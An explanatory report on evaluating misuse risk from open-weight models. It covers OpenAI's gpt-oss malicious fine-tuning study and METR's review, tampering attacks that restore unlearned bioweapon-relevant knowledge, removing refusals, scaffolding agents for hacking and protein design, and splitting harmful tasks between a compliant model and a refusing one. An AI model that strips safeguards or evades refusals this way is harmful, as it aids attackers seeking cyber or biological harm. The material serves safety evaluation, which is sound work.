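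The 4% figure might be higher in some real attacks. The test had to block solution sites, because otherwise it would have measured whether the model could look up answers. But an attacker exploiting a known flaw may well find a published explanation of it. The figure is a better guide to attacks on unfamiliar systems with no published solutions.

The results suggest that in mid-2025 an attacker who spent heavily gained little over one who spent much less. In both domains, specialised training contributed much less than the researchers might have feared, and in biology most of the improvement came from changes that need far less expertise. These findings come from one model and one fairly small collection of training data. They also imply that the danger in cybersecurity would grow mainly as models became generally better at long tasks, an improvement developers were already working hard to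 make.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is limited. OpenAI was testing its own product shortly before release, so it matters what outsiders could check.

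METR reviewed the method but did not run the tests or judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which probably ruled out slow work such as an experiment with human novices.

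METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight. OpenAI did more to improve the tests it had already chosen than to widen their range. It adopted five of the seven suggestions for eliciting more of the model's capabilities, but only two of the six for additional evaluations.

METR judged that OpenAI had fully implemented five of the six urgent recommendations. These included training on biology data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA and rechecking that evaluation, because an earlier version had overestimated model performance. METR cared about ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations at the time on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. It therefore seemed especially important to whether a model would count as "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for giving novices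 meaningful help.

OpenAI did not follow the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. It said it made the decision about "High" capability through a holistic process, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

This weakens the study's central argument, which is that fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average no more capable than o3, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. The test scores support the comparison, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below High, and they can't tell how close it was to the threshold. The margin may have been small, because OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology when it published the study.

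METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR reports that this arrangement did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers about the criteria for High. The review is good evidence that the fine-tuning was competent, but much weaker evidence that the model was safely below the threshold.

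### Why prompt tests give only a lower bound

Testers have reasons to alter a model before testing it besides removing its refusals. Any test result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model, and in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues explain why that bound is loose when testers use only prompts. Testers cannot try every possible prompt, because there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

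When attackers hold a model's weights, the bound is even looser, because the tester has searched the prompts for only one version of the model. A tampering evaluation extends the search to altered versions.

Che and colleagues took the 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove what a model knows about a subject, in this case biology with dangerous uses. They then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. After the attacks, they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%.

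The original model scored 70%. The unlearning method that best balanced removing biology knowledge with keeping the model useful lowered the score to 26%, which looks as if almost no knowledge remained. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though an attacker with the weights could recover most of it.

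Seven of the eight methods failed in this way, with tampering restoring accuracy to 57% or more. With the remaining method, accuracy stayed at 36%, but the model had lost much of its ability to write fluently. Further training could undo the unlearning within 16 steps, each a small update to the weights.

Tampering raised the original model's score by one point, from 70% to 71%. These attacks therefore restored knowledge that earlier training had hidden but added very little. They correspond to the part of the equation hidden by safeguards, although here the safeguard was unlearning rather than refusals. OpenAI's domain-specific training was an attempt to measure the other part, and an assessor needs both measurements.

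The results also matter for closed models. In these experiments, models that were easy to tamper with also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks, and further training usually recovered more of the suppressed capabilities than the best prompt attack did. A developer can therefore use tampering as a rough, conservative estimate of what new jailbreaks might achieve. Tampering also took less computation than the most advanced prompt attacks. But a tampering evaluation covers only the alterations that the testers thought of, so it gives a lower bound on what tampering can achieve.

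### The safety gap grows with model size

If refusals hide capability, they should hide more of it in larger models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The models all date from 2024, so the absolute level of danger measured is out of date, but the pattern across sizes is more likely to hold for newer models.

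An ideal test would put realistic dangerous requests to a model and have experts check the answers. The researchers knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one would be risky. They instead measured two things separately and multiplied them. If $c(m)$ is the share of dangerous requests that version $m$ complies with, and $k(m)$ is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge, then

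$$E(m) = c(m)\,k(m) \qquad\qquad G = E(m_r) - E(m_0)$$

They call $E$ the model's effective dangerous capability and $G$ the safety gap.

In biology, the accuracy of the Llama-3 models rose with size, from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. If the smallest and largest models both reached 95% compliance, their effective capability without safeguards would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05, whatever their size.

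Tests of only the released models would therefore have shown no increase in danger as the models grew, even though the largest knew far more than the smallest. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied with many more dangerous requests than related models did before anyone had altered it, so removing its safeguards made less difference.

These accuracy figures may understate the effect of model size. The questions have four options, so a model could get about 25% by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues don't adjust for this, but rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero gives the smallest model 40% and the largest 80%. By this measure, the largest model has twice the knowledge of the smallest, rather than about one and a half times as much.

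The multiplication is a rough method. It gives the right answer only if a model is as accurate on the dangerous questions it answers as on the harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that it will overestimate the danger if models do worse on the dangerous ones. A multiple-choice score also can't show whether a model could guide somebody through a long project.

The way testers remove safeguards also affects the result. Dombrowski and colleagues trained some copies further and edited the weights of others directly. Training usually made answers to harmless trivia questions worse, by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage to larger models. Editing the weights did not noticeably reduce quality. The multiple-choice scores did not show the damage from training, so a tester who relied on them could measure a weakened model without realising that an attacker would have a better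 one.

The same researchers also included training on harmless data, to simulate a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it for its own purposes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists this among its accident risks. If the company then publishes its version, an attacker gets a model with weaker refusals.

### What has changed since gpt-oss

*TamperBench* (2026) makes these methods easier to use by bringing together attacks, defences and standard measurements in one toolkit, so that researchers can compare models under the same conditions. It measures whether an altered model still refuses harmful requests and how well it does on general benchmarks. The benchmark scores show whether the alteration damaged the model, which helps testers avoid mistaking a broken model for a safe one. But they don't measure dangerous capability, so a developer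 would still have to add its own tests in biology or cybersecurity.

There is still no standard procedure for these tests. According to Casper and colleagues, results can change with training details such as settings and data, and researchers measure an attacker's effort in incompatible ways, including training steps, computation and the amount of text. Most work also focuses on further training and neglects other alterations, such as merging two models. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers may miss dangerous capabilities or add superficial safeguards that happen to do well on the tests they choose.

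Concordia AI and Z.AI call for tests under hostile further training before release, but Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND publication, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They propose evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights, and found that only one family met all four of the practices they label PE1 to PE4, while most met none.

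These two findings are not fully independent, because Casper worked on both. They also cover only what developers have made public, and some developers may test altered models without saying so. But outsiders can't credit a developer for unpublished tests, and the gpt-oss study shows that a company can describe its method in general terms without publishing the altered model.

The reassuring parts of the gpt-oss results are out of date because models have improved since then. All the models in OpenAI's comparison are now more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. The task differs from OpenAI's cyber ranges, and the result doesn't show how much malicious fine-tuning would add. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea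 that open-weight models are still too weak at long technical tasks to matter for hacking.

A developer releasing a model today can't rely on OpenAI's finding that specialised training added little, because a more capable model might learn more from the same training or might not need it. There is too little published evidence on 2026 models to tell which is more common.

### Whether failed attempts count as evidence

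A sceptic might say that these tests can never support a release, because a failure to make the model dangerous may only mean that the testers weren't good enough and somebody better will succeed later. Past results give this argument some support. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences against tampering often claim resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But they know of no defence of this kind that has lasted more than several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked it. The gap may arise because people who hope an attack will fail don't try hard enough to make it work.

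But a failed attempt is still evidence, and how strong it is depends on the testers. Suppose that before testing we think there is a probability $r$ that the attacker in our profile could push the model past some threshold. Let $d$ be the probability that our testers would manage it if the attacker could. If the testers fail, the probability becomes

$$r' = \frac{r(1-d)}{1-rd}$$

As an invented example, suppose $r$ is 30%. If testers with an 80% chance of matching the attacker fail, the risk falls to about 8%. If testers with a 20% chance fail, it falls only to about 26%, which hardly justifies the effort. The sceptic is right that $r'$ never reaches zero unless $d$ is 1, but treating every failure as worthless means assuming that $d$ is always close to 0.

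There are good reasons to think $d$ was fairly high for gpt-oss, at least for further training. OpenAI used its best training methods, which clearly improved the biology scores. In cybersecurity, several different methods all produced little improvement, and the researchers examined why attempts failed instead of only counting the failures. METR's suggestions closed some of the gaps.

Other facts make the result less reassuring. The training data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the software around the model was basic. The researchers suggest that training the model on the documents they had filtered out might add knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. The model's failure to reach the threshold is therefore quite good evidence about attackers who would use similar training methods in 2025, but weaker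 evidence about patient attackers with better tools.

Testers can also measure $d$ instead of guessing it, for example by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing whether they can recover it. Researchers have built "password-locked" models for this purpose, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. If a team can't bring out an ability it knows is there, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. But a team that is good at recovering hidden abilities might still be bad at teaching a model new ones, which this test doesn't measure.

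Testers should report how scores changed as they spent their budget, along with the final score, so that readers can see whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. A score that levelled off after a tenth of the budget is more reassuring than one that was still rising at the end, although a better method might raise it further.

Finally, $d$ falls over time as attackers' methods improve. One advantage of published weights is that outsiders can repeat the tests with newer methods without asking the developer. If they find that an old model has become dangerous, defenders at least learn about the threat.

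## Testing the model with tools, retrieval and other software

An attacker who has a model's weights can make it more capable by retraining it, but connecting it to other software is usually cheaper and leaves the weights unchanged. Many capability tests don't measure the effect of adding software, because they only put written questions to the model and give it nothing beyond the prompt.

A bare-model test measures something that few serious attackers would use. Someone who wants to break into a network will give the model a command line, because the model can't touch the network without one. In the notation used earlier, with $\varnothing$ for no additions, the test misses

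$$\Delta_{\text{tools}}(m) = \max_{a,\,p} h(m, a, p) - \max_{p} h(m, \varnothing, p)$$

Adding tools can't reduce what an attacker is able to do with the model, because the attacker can always leave a tool out. A badly chosen tool can still make a particular attempt worse.

An attacker needs few resources to close the gap. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. When a technique required further training, it typically took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. Developers now train most leading models to use tools before release, so an attacker can often skip further training and download the software that connects the model to its tools.

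The gap also grows after release as people build better search engines, scientific programs and agent software that an old model can use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that others can build a general-purpose model into systems its developer never considered. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best additions available and treating even that result as a lower bound.

### Search and code execution

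With web search, the model writes a query, and a program runs it and adds the best-matching passages to the model's next prompt. Document retrieval works the same way on a private collection, such as a set of technical papers. Both help when the model's knowledge is incomplete or out of date.

The gain from retrieval depends on whether the collection being searched contains what the task needs. Davidson and colleagues describe an early retrieval system that improved one model's predictions of Wikipedia text more than a 43-fold increase in training computation did. The system made almost no difference on two other sets of text. Retrieval also helps little when nobody has written the answer down, or when the hard part is carrying out a long task, as it is when gpt-oss attempts hacking.

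Code execution lets the model write a program, run it, and read the output. Language models make mistakes when they calculate in prose, and they often miss them on rereading. A program calculates exactly, can try thousands of possibilities, and returns an error message when it crashes.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, describes a model building its own tools. In one trial, ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks, let OpenAI's flagship model run code while playing puzzle games. Astra wrote map readers, search procedures and planners for each game, and small software libraries for the more complex ones. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

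Code execution helps most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program crash, and less on tasks that need a physical check, such as growing a cell culture.

### The same weights on two harnesses

A language model starts each request with only the text it receives. It can take in a limited amount of text, so on a long task the scaffold has to select which earlier observations, plans and reasoning to include. If the scaffold drops something important, the model has to work it out again or carry on without it.

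The clearest recent measurement of this effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The test measures no dangerous skill, but it is useful here because ARC Prize ran the same model, GPT-6 Astra, on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long.

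| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results on each harness and come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gain ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so an attacker doesn't necessarily pay more for a better scaffold.

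OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself and wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize later found the same pattern with Astra.

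Someone who holds a model's weights doesn't need a provider to offer these settings, because the model's reasoning is all on their own machine and they can keep as much of it as fits in its context window. A tester who assesses an open-weight model on a harness that discards reasoning is therefore testing it under a limitation that an attacker can easily remove.

The size of the gain won't carry over to dangerous tasks in general. Memory is unusually helpful in these games because players do better when they remember what earlier moves revealed. It would help much less on a question that takes one step to answer.

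These results also show how easy it is to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. An assessor checking whether a new open-weight model adds to the danger from older ones could also make this mistake by testing the new model with newer software than the older models were tested with.

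### Security agents

In scaffolds for hacking, one copy of the model often acts as supervisor and assigns jobs to sub-agents, each with its own tools and a short, clean starting prompt. This keeps the details of one job from crowding out the rest. The approach can fail when the supervisor gives a poor instruction or a sub-agent leaves something important out of its report.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tried to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. It tested several scaffolds running GPT-5, including OpenAI's general coding agent Codex and a purpose-built system called ARTEMIS, which used GPT-5 as both supervisor and sub-agents. The paper attributes the differences among them to scaffolding. A second version of ARTEMIS, which used other models, submitted the same number of vulnerabilities as the first but performed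 significantly differently, which the paper attributes to the models' knowledge of security. An assessor therefore can't treat the result from one scaffold as the model's ability, or assume that a good scaffold makes up for a weaker model.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) tested another purpose-built agent on the 46 hacking puzzles from picoCTF 2024, a public contest, after it had ended. The agent solved 19, which would have put it in the top 23.6% of teams, and clearly outperformed an earlier framework. It did worst on puzzles that required graphical security tools, which its software could not operate.

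That weakness is in the scaffold, so a later scaffold that can operate graphical programs might remove it without any change to the model. However, the contest took place in May 2024, and the model's training data may include published solutions, so the comparison with human teams probably overstates the model's ability.

Refusals can completely hide the effect of adding tools, because a model that declines a task will improve little when given better tools. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that refusals can largely determine the scores of some 2026 models on offensive security tasks. Testers should therefore add tools to a version of the model whose refusals they have already removed, preferably one that also has domain-specific training.

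### Language models that operate biology software

A language model working in text cannot do some calculations, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Specialised programs do these well but have usually needed an expert to run them. The concern is that a language model could do part of the expert's work.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested this on a protein-design workflow that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. They split the workflow into one planning task and eight practical steps, ran 15 models ten times on each, and gave three of the tasks to 11 human experts. Seven of the models, all closed, refused every task. The table shows average scores out of 1 for some of the others, most of which date from 2025.

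| | Writing the plan | Running a design program | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have ranked first on a written test because it wrote the best plans, but it was the worst at running the program. Bare-model tests can therefore also overstate how useful a model is to an attacker, at least until someone builds a scaffold that suits it.

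The scores for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are low largely because these models often ended a run without using any tools. When Cai and colleagues excluded those runs, the scores for running the design program rose to 0.96 and 0.97, above the human average. An attacker could get much of this improvement with a scaffold that detects an early stop and restarts the run. However, judging by the averages, the higher scores come from only about five runs for Kimi K2 and three for DeepSeek V3.2.

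Doing each step well is still a long way from doing the whole job. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight practical steps. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates to estimate how often a model would complete the full workflow, which for Gemini 3 Pro gives

$$1.0 \times 1.0 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 \times 1.0 \times 0.6 = 0.027$$

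or just under 3%. Even this assumes that the software is already installed and that each step starts from correct earlier results, because the test supplied both. An expert who checked the work after every step and repeated the failures would do much better than 3%, while a novice might not recognise a failure.

ABLE did not test models without tools, so it shows how well the models operated the software but not how much the software added. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared results with and without tools. It gave 15 recent models 30 protein-design tasks with hazardous aims and scored the proposals mostly against existing laboratory measurements. Without tools, the proposals scored 0.359 standard deviations above the average measured variant. After up to four rounds of revision with six kinds of biological software, they scored 0.475. The share of proposals in the most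 hazardous tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a significant amplification of the risk, but most of the performance came from the models themselves. Random choices would land in the top tenth 10% of the time. The models without tools scored 11.4 percentage points above that, and the tools and extra rounds together added another 2.1. As a control, the researchers had models revise their proposals without tools, but the results were too noisy to show how much of the small gain came from the tools and how much from the extra rounds.

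Tools also made some designs worse. In one task, one program's output was strongly negatively correlated with the laboratory results, and some models that relied on it produced lower-scoring proposals. Domain software helps only if it measures the property the user cares about, and the user or the model has to detect when it doesn't.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a third study with broadly similar findings, reports that every agent tested beat the median human expert on three tasks combining biology with programming. The agents were strongest where published knowledge and well-documented methods were enough, and weaker where the task needed original reasoning. None of the three studies shows that a person could turn a model's output into a working biological weapon.

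### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

An attacker can also add a second model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies pairs in which a capable model refuses harmful requests and a weaker one complies. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that is harmless on its own and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to the capable model and the harmful part to the weaker one. The attacker doesn't have to jailbreak either model, because the capable model receives only acceptable requests.

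The main experiment had 300 tasks, each requiring a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison still illustrates the problem.

| Weaker model | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

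Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0% because it refused. The middle column is the control, in which the weaker model did both parts itself. The low scores there mean that the improvement came from the second model, not from splitting the task. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the programs, and a model had also written the tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump as large as 3% to 43%.

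Testing the models one at a time can't reveal what they can do together. Suppose the capable model succeeds at the difficult part of a task 90% of the time but never does the harmful part, while the weaker model succeeds at the difficult part 5% of the time and the harmful part 90% of the time. If success on the two parts is independent, the models alone complete the task 0% and 4.5% of the time, so separate assessments could correctly find that each model almost never completes it. With the capable model doing the difficult part and the weaker model doing the harmful part, they complete the task 81% of the time.

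Someone who has the weights of a leading model, with its refusals removed, doesn't need to combine it with another model. Combining models is more useful when the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. The attacker can then run an altered open-weight model for the harmful parts of a task and buy help with the difficult parts through a closed model's API, where the provider sees only innocent requests. An assessor should therefore test an open-weight model together with the strongest closed model an attacker could use. The closed model's developer has a similar problem, since the danger from its product depends partly on which open-weight models exist.

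Jones and colleagues recommend repeating such tests throughout a model's life, because each new release creates new combinations. But some tasks cannot be split in a way that avoids the capable model's safeguards. If the difficult part is recognisably dangerous in itself, the capable model will refuse it, and the attacker will still need a jailbreak.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a biology test and ten on a hacking test may represent very different improvements. To put such gains on a common scale, Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, as the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the effect of an augmentation. If a model trained with computation $C$ reaches some score with the augmentation, and a similar model would need computation $C'$ to reach the same score without it, then

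$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that other researchers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The CEG on those questions is therefore more than 20. On translation, the CEG is about 1, meaning no gain, even though Toolformer could use a translation program.

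A lower bound like this is often the best anyone can do, but with enough data a formula gives an estimate. Suppose a benchmark score rises by $\beta$ points for every tenfold increase in training computation. An augmentation that adds $\delta$ points then has

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\delta/\beta}$$

In another of the paper's examples, 200 times more training computation raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%, which makes $\beta$ about 8.7. A better method of choosing among many proposed solutions added 8 points. The formula gives a CEG of about 8, so the method improved the score about as much as an eightfold increase in training computation would.

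Most of the augmentations in the review had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. These figures date from 2023 or earlier, and Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose benchmarks where their own methods did well. A CEG can also be high because extra training hardly helps on that benchmark, rather than because the augmentation helps a lot.

The measure can't be applied to many agents. A bare model can't operate a computer, however much computation went into training it, so $C'$ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead.

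Multiplying the CEGs of several augmentations can overstate their combined effect, because the augmentations may fix the same errors. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, and the model loses 20 points to arithmetic slips. A calculator fixes those slips and raises the score to 60%, a CEG of 10. The ability to run code fixes the same slips, so its CEG is also 10. Multiplying the two gives 100, which corresponds to a score of 80%, but the model with both tools still scores 60%.

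Two tools can also help an agent more together than separately. Search and a better memory, for example, may each be useless alone because the agent needs to both find information and remember it. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish as augmentations are added, but they found too few studies that reported both individual and combined results to be sure.

### A margin for tools that don't exist yet

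Because tools will improve after a model's release, Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, which means taking protective measures before the model's capabilities reach the level considered dangerous. They cite an early Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time.

The CEG suggests a way to work out how large the margin should be. Suppose a score of $T$ would be dangerous, and that over the period of concern the assessor expects new tools to have a combined CEG of $g$. The developer should then act when the model's score reaches

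$$T - \beta \log_{10} g$$

To use invented numbers, if $T$ is 60% and a tenfold increase in training is worth 10 points, an expected gain $g$ of 5 means acting at about 53%, and a gain of 20 means acting at about 47%. Choosing $g$ is a matter of judgement, but writing it down lets other people see and dispute the assumption.

The factor $g$ should cover only improvements beyond the tools already in the test. A developer that has tested only the bare model has to allow for today's tools as well as future ones, so it needs a larger margin than one that has tested the model with strong tools. The margin should also be larger for open-weight models. Davidson and colleagues note that developers need a smaller margin if they can watch how people use a model and respond to what they see, and publishing the weights gives up most of that ability.

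The formula can't account for a tool that makes a previously impossible task possible. To estimate the effect of such a tool, testers can remove the obstacle by hand and see how far the model gets. Cai and colleagues did something similar by giving the models correct results from earlier steps. If a model fails only one step out of eight, a single new tool might be enough to complete the workflow, but if it fails six, the developer has more reason to think that better tools alone won't make the model dangerous soon.

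### Whether a general scaffold is enough

Building special software for every dangerous task would be expensive for assessors, and is arguably unnecessary. A capable model with a command line, a browser and a good memory can write or install many other tools for itself, as Astra did for its puzzle games, so one good general scaffold might capture most of $\Delta_{\text{tools}}$.

Some results support this. *HackWorld* (2025) tested six agents that operate a computer through its screen on 36 web-hacking challenges and varied how they perceived the screen. The differences in success were not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the agents were limited by their reasoning, planning and tool use. But this is fairly weak evidence that perception had no effect. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved nothing under any condition, so its score could not drop, and 36 challenges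 are too few to detect a moderate difference. The modest gains in DRYLAB-Bench are perhaps better support, since they come from specialised tools and much newer models.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason to be cautious about the argument. Tests with the Standard harness, which is a general one, didn't show more than a third of what Astra could do. The argument is more convincing when someone has tuned the scaffold to the model. The argument also assumes that the model can get the tools it needs. Many tests cut off internet access, so the model can't download a specialised program that an attacker would install.

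A tester can find out for a particular model by removing one component at a time, which researchers call ablation. If $A$ is the full set of components, the contribution of component $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = h(m, A) - h(m, A \setminus \{i\})$$

In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran hacking benchmarks on two open-source models, removing either the Python tool or the command-line tools to see how the success rate changed. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) varies the whole scaffold instead, running several models on four harnesses to separate the model's effect from that of the software around it.

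Removing one component at a time can mislead testers when two components do the same job. In the arithmetic example above, removing only the calculator or only code execution would change nothing, so a tester might conclude that neither helped. Testers should also add components one at a time to the bare model, and remove likely substitutes together.

Evaluators can also use the bare-model run to check whether the model learned the answers in training. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that some models scored highly without tools on a public benchmark about investigating intrusions, although the task is supposed to depend on searching security records. They had probably learned the answers in training. A high score with tools would then be weak evidence of how well the model uses them.

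Small benchmarks make results harder to compare. Cybench, one of the benchmarks in the government exercise, has 40 tasks. If a model solves about half of them, two independent runs can differ by up to about 22 percentage points by chance alone, at the usual 95% level. With the 920 tasks in the expanded version of CyberGym-E2E, that difference falls to about 5 points. Repeating each task reduces some of the noise, but 40 tasks still can't cover everything an attacker might try.

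To test the general-scaffold argument directly, a developer could give a skilled team a few weeks to beat its general scaffold on one dangerous task, using the same model and the same computing budget per attempt. If the team gains almost nothing, the general scaffold is probably adequate for that task. The developer would have to repeat the test for its next model. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from augmentation, and a tool that one model can't use well may help its successor.

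## Testing with more attempts and longer runs

An attacker who has altered a model and connected it to good tools can get still more from it by using more inference-time compute, the computation a model needs while it is running. They can give it the same task a hundred times, choose its most common answer, or leave one run going for days. Someone with the weights can do this without a provider limiting or logging it. A test that allows one short attempt per task can therefore miss much of what this attacker could do.

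### Repeated attempts

Let $p$ now stand for the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. As with repeated attempts at theft, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time looks nearly useless in a single-attempt test. Over 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

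Testers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Suppose they run a task $n$ times and count $c$ successes. Using $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an answer that is too low on average, because the formula curves. The standard estimator instead considers every way of picking $k$ of the $n$ runs, and works out what share of these picks contain at least one success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

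With 2 successes in 20 runs, this puts pass@5 at 45%, against 41% from the cruder method.

The estimator doesn't work for more attempts than the testers made, and if every run failed, it gives zero for any $k$. OpenAI scored gpt-oss on hacking challenges by pass@12. A model with a true success rate of 5% on a challenge would fail all 12 attempts more than half the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

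### Why the average success rate isn't enough

The formula applies to one task at a time. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into it can give a badly wrong answer, as two invented sets of tasks show. In both sets, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average. Every task in the first set has that success rate, while in the second set, half the tasks have a 4% success rate and the rest are never solved.

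| Attempts per task | Every task at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The two sets are hard to tell apart after ten attempts but differ widely after 100, so a tester who stopped at ten would have little idea which kind of benchmark they had.

Real benchmarks usually contain tasks of varying difficulty. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how this affects the failure rate as attempts increase. On each task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over a benchmark, it often shrinks much more slowly, because a few tasks with tiny success rates account for most of the remaining failures. If the density of tasks with success rate $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, the share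 still unsolved after $k$ attempts falls roughly as $k^{-b}$ when $k$ is large. With $b$ at 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the unsolved share to a tenth. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law, assuming that every answer can be checked perfectly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on mathematics problems and on jailbreak attempts against models that are now old. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, but it supports their account. Attackers could jailbreak it on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the curve, and the success rate rose faster than a power law would predict. Testers should therefore publish success rates task by task. They can also fit a distribution to those rates to forecast success over more attempts. In simulations, this method had about a tenth of the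 error of extending the average curve.

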